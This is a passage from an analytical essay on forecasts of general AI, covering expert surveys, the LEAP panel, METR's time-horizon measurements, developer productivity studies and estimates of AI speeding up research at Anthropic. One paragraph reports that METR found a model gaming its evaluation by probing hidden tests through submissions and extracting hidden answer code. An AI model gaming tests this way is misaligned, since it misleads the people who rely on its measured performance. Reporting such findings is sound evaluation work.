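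From 2016 to 2022, the date surveyed experts forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved, while their date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later. Over the next 14 months or so, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier.

It is hard to say what researchers based those large shifts on. AI Impacts also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years. The expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had predicted when machines would do everything by considering what machines still couldn't do, the two sets of dates should have moved by more similar amounts. More likely, ChatGPT changed their general impression of how close AI was.

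The 2023 respondents also gave little support to the idea that general AI is mainly a software problem. Grace and colleagues asked how much AI progress would have slowed over the previous decade if each of five inputs had grown only half as much. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it the most, while less work by researchers and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. The differences were modest, though, and some respondents probably misunderstood the question, since so many answered 0% or 100%.

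AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Its report is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which suggests that the forecast dates had moved earlier again. The researchers still expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a famous mathematical problem, but AI solved it in less than two years.

### Why full automation came 69 years later

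The 2023 dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, look inconsistent. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they do, including AI research, and then leave it unused for generations.

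Few individual researchers can have believed that, because AI Impacts asked the two questions of different random groups, 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Random groups that large should have similar views on average, so the gap must come mostly from the questions. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities.

One possibility is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who feared a world war would then give a later date for FAOL. The figures in Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, make it possible to check how much disruption this would require. Researchers gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2051. Without disruption, they gave HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance by then. If disruption explained the whole gap, the chance of science continuing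 undisturbed until 2051 could be at most

0.20 / 0.50 = 40%

AI researchers would have to think there was at least a 60% chance of a disaster large enough to hold back AI by the middle of the century. Some may think so, but it is hard to believe that this is the average view.

Another possibility is that people thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. This probably explains some of the gap. However, AI Impacts also asked the FAOL group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. If they had been thinking mainly about the difficulty of building robots, more of them should have named jobs like plumbing.

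The order of the questions may matter more. Before they gave a date for FAOL, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and think of a job that would last even longer. This exercise makes the obstacles vivid, whereas "every task" is abstract. Hanson's argument that people are overconfident about distant, abstract things would favour the later date. But the exercise could also mislead people. Many of them chose their own kind of work as the hardest to automate, yet programming was one of the first kinds of office work that AI changed.

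Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. That would make 2116 much less surprising, because laws, customs and customers' preferences could protect some jobs for a very long time, but it would also make the date nearly useless as a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

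AI Impacts also asked for dates in two ways. It asked half of the respondents for the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

One group was asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other was asked for the probability within a given number of years. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both questions, but the first group predicted earlier dates. In Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers, the first group's median for a 50% chance was 20 years, while the second group's median was only a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. After Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers into a single forecast, the time until a 50% chance was 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second.

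Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between around 2040 and around 2057. That 17-year difference from wording alone is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A change in wording doesn't explain that shift, though, because AI Impacts asked in both ways each time.

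### Combining the answers

Each respondent gave three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. AI Impacts drew a smooth curve through or near each person's points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and tested how much each step affects the result.

The curves fit some people's answers poorly. AI Impacts had used a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which generally can't pass through three points. One person gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but their fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these with curves that match all three points exactly, and found that the combined forecast barely changed.

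The choice of average matters much more. Suppose five experts give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 52% and 90% that machines will be able to do every job by 2050. The mean is 30% and the median is 5%. Two confident experts raise the mean, but the median would still be 5% if both had said 6%. Opinions about FAOL were split in a similar way. Adamczewski looked at the chances experts gave for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so there was hardly a typical answer.

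He also considered a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the result of this method falls to 1.0%. He couldn't use it for the survey because many people's curves reached zero or 100%, and a single such curve would force the combined result to the same value, whatever everyone else answered.

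In the end he used the median and treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question, with equal weight:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same 2023 answers can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski's calculation puts full automation of labor (FAOL) at 2110 instead of the published 2116. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. Someone who thinks the FAOL group was predicting adoption has reason to favor a date closer to 2047.

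His best argument for merging them is that readers choose one date anyway. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the earlier date and one gave both. He would rather people quoted a range. He also reports that the middle half of the experts gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. The experts may not have realised how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

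### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, gives a more recent answer. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined general AI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
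- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is far above minimal competence. An AI accountant as good as the median accountant would not meet it, nor would a system that met it in every office job except one. The panel's dates are therefore too late for a minimally competent system, but nobody asked the panel by how much.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

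It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts give general AI a 50% chance. The date leaves out the 20% of cases in which general AI doesn't arrive this century. Those cases would all have late dates or none, so leaving them out makes the median earlier. To put them back, multiply each chance by 0.8:

| By the end of | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
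| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different people's answers. The correction is larger when arrival is less likely. If the chance of arrival this century were 60%, the overall median would fall after 2065, and if it were below 50%, there would be no median date this century. Müller and Bostrom similarly left out people who answered "never", but this made little difference because only seven of their 170 respondents gave that answer for the 50% date.

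Strictly, the panel forecast whether more than half of its own members will agree that general AI exists. This gives the question a clear test, but agreement may lag behind the arrival of general AI, and the arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that it will.

According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented an earlier result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say progress most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could be certain that the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of her colleagues to think it has. The institute corrected its report, and the 2026 question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability of a majority.

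### A forecast below 1%

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer reached a far lower estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions that must all be met by 2043, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. The last two columns use more optimistic probabilities. The first adds ten percentage points to every probability below 90% and halves the risk of failure in the other three steps, and the second halves the risk of failure in every step.

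| Step | Their chance | Slightly higher | Half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 56% | 73% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 80% | 85% |
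| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.0%** | **12%** |

The first two steps leave a 24% chance, which falls to 3.8% after including the cost of running the system. Including robots and chips lowers it to about 1.1%, and including the five possible derailments lowers it to 0.4%. Nobody can reliably tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance on such questions, but raising ten estimates from 60% to 70% would make the result about five times as high.

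Critics of this kind of calculation object that the steps are not independent, since success in one makes the others more likely. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer had anticipated this. Each of their chances assumes that the earlier steps have already succeeded, and multiplying such chances is correct:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The mathematics is right, but to judge the cost step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which somebody already has AI that can learn any job faster than a person. Companies in that world would have strong reasons to make the AI cheaper, and the AI could help them. A forecaster can easily give a figure that suits today's world instead. If the right figures for that world were 50% for cost and 80% for chips and power, those two changes alone would raise the result from 0.4% to 2.2%.

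The method also depends on every step being necessary. Most of them are for the contest's target, but minimally competent general AI doesn't need robots, faster-than-human learning or enough chips to do most of the world's work. Removing those three steps raises the product of the probabilities to 3.6%, and removing the limit on cost as well raises it to 23%. These figures are rough because the remaining probabilities were estimated assuming the removed steps had succeeded, but they show how much of the pessimism comes from the choice of target.

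The first number is the most interesting for the argument from slow software, because two of the most pessimistic forecasters of 2023 thought it more likely than not that people would invent the necessary algorithms within twenty years. Their doubts were mostly about cost, chips and politics. A sceptic can cite their 0.4% as support for a late date, but not for the claim that slow software progress will cause the delay.

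### Who answers, and when

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on who is surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median of 2033 for general AI. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think general AI is far off are less likely to choose a career preventing its dangers. The 421 people who forecast AI's test scores for 2025 had also volunteered for their survey, and their median for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes their dates as fairly aggressive.

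AI Impacts avoids much of this by inviting everyone who published at certain conferences, but 85% of those it invited in 2023 did not take part. Forecasts also varied with researchers' backgrounds. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replied that it had asked about extinction and similar outcomes in four different ways, and the median was 5% or 10% each time. That is a good defence of the risk estimates, but it doesn't apply to the predicted dates, which different wordings moved by 17 years in one case and 69 in another.

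It is less clear whether to trust AI experts or skilled forecasters. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters do, but Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. On the LEAP question the choice hardly matters, since the two groups' medians are three years apart. Their agreement is less reassuring because both groups recently underestimated AI progress.

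A simpler problem is that the answers are old. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and it was doing so within three. The survey's 2047 and 2116 forecasts came from the same group of researchers. The LEAP answers are much newer, but they were collected four months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

Some forecasters have since changed their minds quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

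The LEAP panel's forecasts have changed more slowly. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups have probably moved their dates for general AI earlier since May, but perhaps not by much.

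One of the panel's other forecasts can be checked long before 2050. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. AI had already passed three hours before the survey closed, and reaching eight hours from there takes fewer than one and a half doublings.

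## When AI does the software work

Step 3 of the sceptic's argument is that future progress will resemble past progress. People wrote nearly all past software, so the past rate of progress reflects how fast people work. If AI takes over most of the programming, that rate may stop being a useful guide, as the old rate for mathematical conjectures did in 2026. Whether it does depends on how much of the work AI can do unaided and how much the rest of the work slows progress.

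### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The LEAP panel's eight-hour forecast uses the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in 2025. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, took a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats took 56 minutes. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

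Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. AI usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fitted a curve to this decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which it has a one-half chance of success), and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If o3's 80% horizon was five times shorter, *β* is 0.86, and the curve gives o3 an 80% chance on a 22-minute task and a 20% chance on one that takes a person about nine hours.

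The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works. A model might spend five minutes on a two-hour task, whether it succeeds or fails.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Between then and 2025, that horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon grew at almost the same pace. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

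In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. A blog post on the new version, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep raising the share of compute they spend on training models to reason.

Growth had not slowed by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months. That is roughly consistent with the rise from 110 minutes to 40 hours in about 17 months, which is 4.5 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.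 At the pace METR published in 2025, the horizon would have reached only about ten hours in that time.

If the working week is the 50% horizon and the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon is now 7 to 10 hours. So AI may already have reached the eight hours that the median LEAP expert expected by 2030.

### How much to trust the horizon

The pace of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. METR had treated the human time for each task as exact, although it often came from only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Astra's horizon of a working week could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The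 doubling time could also be biased if METR happened to use stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of its tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. They also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

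Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain because METR has few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Astra seems to have reached about 40 hours by September.

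Cheating makes the measurement even harder. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its submissions to learn what was in a task's hidden tests, and in another case had extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated its cheating attempts.

The length of a task in METR's test also depends on whose time is measured. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI's success rate was consistent with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a job that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take someone who knows the program two to eight hours. Employers mostly rely on people who already know the job, so an AI that can do a "week of work" on METR's test may replace much less than a week of an experienced employee's time.

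The tasks in the original test also have answers that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues found AI did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though it was improving on them just as quickly. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

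The best evidence for the sceptic comes from inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data published by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs at their own employees' research work. He estimates that, at 80% success, the horizon on METR's kind of test is 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available in September, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours on the test, which is 133 times OpenAI's real-work figure of about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the famous forecasts implied.

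The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high, because Naam extrapolated it from a different index of AI ability. But even 7 to 10 hours is 35 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon. That could explain part of the gap, but it would not so easily explain slow growth.

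### How much faster developers work

METR has also measured how AI affects software developers' productivity. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

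This was the best-designed study of its kind, and it is a reason to doubt any self-reported speed-up. It is weaker evidence about AI in late 2026, because the developers used models from early 2025 and knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant.

METR tried again, and in February 2026 it estimated that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. By July, developers preferred working with AI so strongly that METR could not run a randomised trial (Kwa, 2026). People in a METR survey estimated that they worked about twice as fast with AI.

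As a result, researchers can no longer use the most reliable method, just as AI has become much better, and they have to rely on surveys instead. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions from a survey of its staff that had a small sample and questions that are hard to answer accurately.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

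### Two large rewrites

Some software projects have nevertheless gone far faster than most people would have expected a few years ago. Jarred Sumner describes one in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in a language called Zig. With one engineer supervising, Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, a rate of nearly 50,000 lines a day.

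GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team one or two years. If so, the project was three to seven times faster, and the saving in labour was even larger.

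Lanier had given up hope that large, complicated programs could be reworked quickly, so these projects are direct evidence against his view. They are weaker evidence against Fred Brooks's view, because in a rewrite the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. People had done most of what Brooks called the essential work years before the rewrite.

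### The work that stays slow

Brooks's arithmetic also applies to AI. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of a project's old working time and does that part *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If AI does 80% of the work instantly, *f* / *s* is zero and the project still takes 20% of its old time, so the speed-up is limited to 1 / 0.2 = 5 times.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant | Time for 100 years of progress, if AI is instant |
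|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 50 years |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 20 years |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 10 years |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 5 years |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 1 year |

People usually cite this formula against rapid progress, and it does show that automatic programming wouldn't make everything instant. But a fivefold speed-up would reduce a century of work to 20 years. AI's share of the work is also unlikely to stay at 80%. Once AI does its share almost instantly, each halving of the work left to people doubles the overall speed.

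The formula assumes that a project always needs coding and other work in the same proportions. Kwa tested this against Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding and still needed the same proportions, no coding tool could have more than doubled their code output. So either extra code can partly replace other work, or much of the extra code has little value.

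Kwa's main calculation lies between these extremes. If a researcher spends half her time on code, producing eight times as much code multiplies her total output by √8, or about 2.8. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same task, the real increase in code is only 4.4-fold, and her output rises 2.1-fold. Kwa guesses that the multiplier is about 2.5 after allowing for such problems, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

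AI progress would speed up by even less than that, because researchers also need compute to run their experiments. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute grows as usual, making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up research about 1.7 times. Doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive.

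### Anthropic's progress in 2026

From August to October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

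METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

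That figure depends on how one reads the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. A forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), redraws METR's graph and finds that it is also fitted well by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

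METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for the 80% figure are among the missing parts. She works at METR but had not seen the full report.

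Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research, even though it was about to sell shares to the public and had a reason to look impressive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a company report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added in the private version that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

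If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so doubling the total pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster. That fits the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls, but METR's own trial showed that people can badly misjudge such speed-ups.

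### From a doubled pace to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, treats METR's estimate as the most important recent evidence about when general AI will arrive. Lifland and colleagues converted it into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Three months earlier, even the version of their own model with the fastest assumptions put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

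They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending staff members' own reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. A third method runs the group's full model many times, keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, and gives a median of February 2027. The group's overall forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Its members see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

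Several of these methods start from METR's estimate, so they would all be wrong together if it were too high.

Readers can check an earlier version of their reasoning by hand. In August the group forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding 2 times as fast, that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast, and that the gain, which is this multiple minus 1, doubled every five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

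If the starting point is METR's lowest figure, 1.04, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19. That takes 8.9 doublings and leads to the spring of 2030, only two years later than with 4.2 doublings. The assumed doubling time matters much more. If the gain doubled every two years instead of every five months, 4.2 doublings would take until early 2035, and 8.9 would take until 2044. The five-month figure comes mainly from staff surveys at Anthropic, adjusted by the forecasters' judgement.

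Their dates have moved in both directions. *AI 2027*, written in April 2025, had AI taking over programming by about the start of 2027. By the start of 2026 the group expected it considerably later, and then its dates moved earlier again. The medians for an automated coder were:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| about January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
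| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's horizons. But Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this reduction alone moves the date about six months earlier.

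Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, and revising it in both directions is better than always finding a reason to move it earlier. But changes of two years within eight months show that the exact dates deserve little confidence. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

### Tadepalli's reply

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to METR's report, after first writing an explanation that largely endorsed it. His most important objection, as far as general AI is concerned, is that AI could automate AI research without being competent at everything else. Many people who expect general AI to take a long time never doubted that AI would become good at AI research. They think it will then have to wait for something from outside the laboratory, such as data on how people do other jobs,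 a step that METR's report doesn't cover.

Another objection is that the acceleration may have come partly from an increase in the compute that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experiment compute. Tadepalli calculates from Greenblatt's formula that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks Anthropic must have increased it, because a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

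He also finds the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported impossible to believe. If the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to have current models instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their compute. By the same method, this implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast, which speeds up total progress by 10–12%.

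Together, the two effects give 1.24 × 1.11 = 1.38. This is well short of METR's central estimate of two, leaving much of that estimate unexplained, but it is almost exactly the 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies' models. Tadepalli's argument does not account for a weakness in the OpenAI survey, which compares new models with GPT-5.2. That model was already good at programming, so the comparison leaves out whatever AI had contributed before. He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger than the survey implies.

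His final piece of evidence is that Google's newest models caught up with the leaders in autumn 2026, although observers thought its internal models were weaker. That would be surprising if being ahead now depended mainly on having better internal AI.

Others take a position in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although it was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers.

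Tadepalli's first objection is the strongest, and the bottleneck formula shows how long a delay it can justify. Suppose general AI is 20 years away at the old pace. If 16 of those years are AI research and 4 are slow work in the outside world, such as watching how an AI performs in a job over many months, instant research still leaves 4 years, or 10 if the slow work takes 10. To defend a forecast of several decades, the sceptic has to argue that several decades of the remaining work can't go any faster when AI research does. That is hard to believe for minimally competent general AI, which doesn't need to master physical work or outdo experts, though a delay of five or ten years is easy to believe.

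### What to watch until the end of 2028

The time horizon on METR's test will become less useful, because few people can afford to time experts on tasks that take months. The horizon on real work is a better measure, and both sides can accept it. From Naam's figure of 12 minutes at OpenAI, it would grow to about 13 hours in two years if it doubled every four months, but to only 48 minutes if it doubled every year. If companies report which tasks their own employees also failed at, impossible tasks will no longer distort the comparison.

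Figures on experimental compute would test Tadepalli's explanation. If Anthropic's faster progress came mostly from a larger model and more experiments, it should slow down when spending on them stops rising so fast, but if AI is causing the speedup, progress should keep accelerating even then. Outsiders can only distinguish these explanations if the companies publish the kind of information Anthropic removed from METR's report.

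Hiring is evidence of AI progress that is harder to fake. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would have little reason to compete for human ones, so if the leading laboratories are still paying human researchers large salaries at the end of 2028, the AI Futures Project's forecast was probably wrong.

An ordinary office job would test the sceptic's view outside AI research. If a model works in one for six months, remembers the corrections it is given and meets the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, that would show that progress has spread beyond checkable tasks. If AI research is largely automated by 2028 and no model can yet do this, Tadepalli will have been right about the most important point.

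## Whether a distant date makes present fear unwarranted

Step 5 of the sceptic's argument, that a danger decades away does not justify fear now, could be wrong even if general AI is decades away.

### Mars and the asteroid

The best-known version of step 5 comes from the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet.

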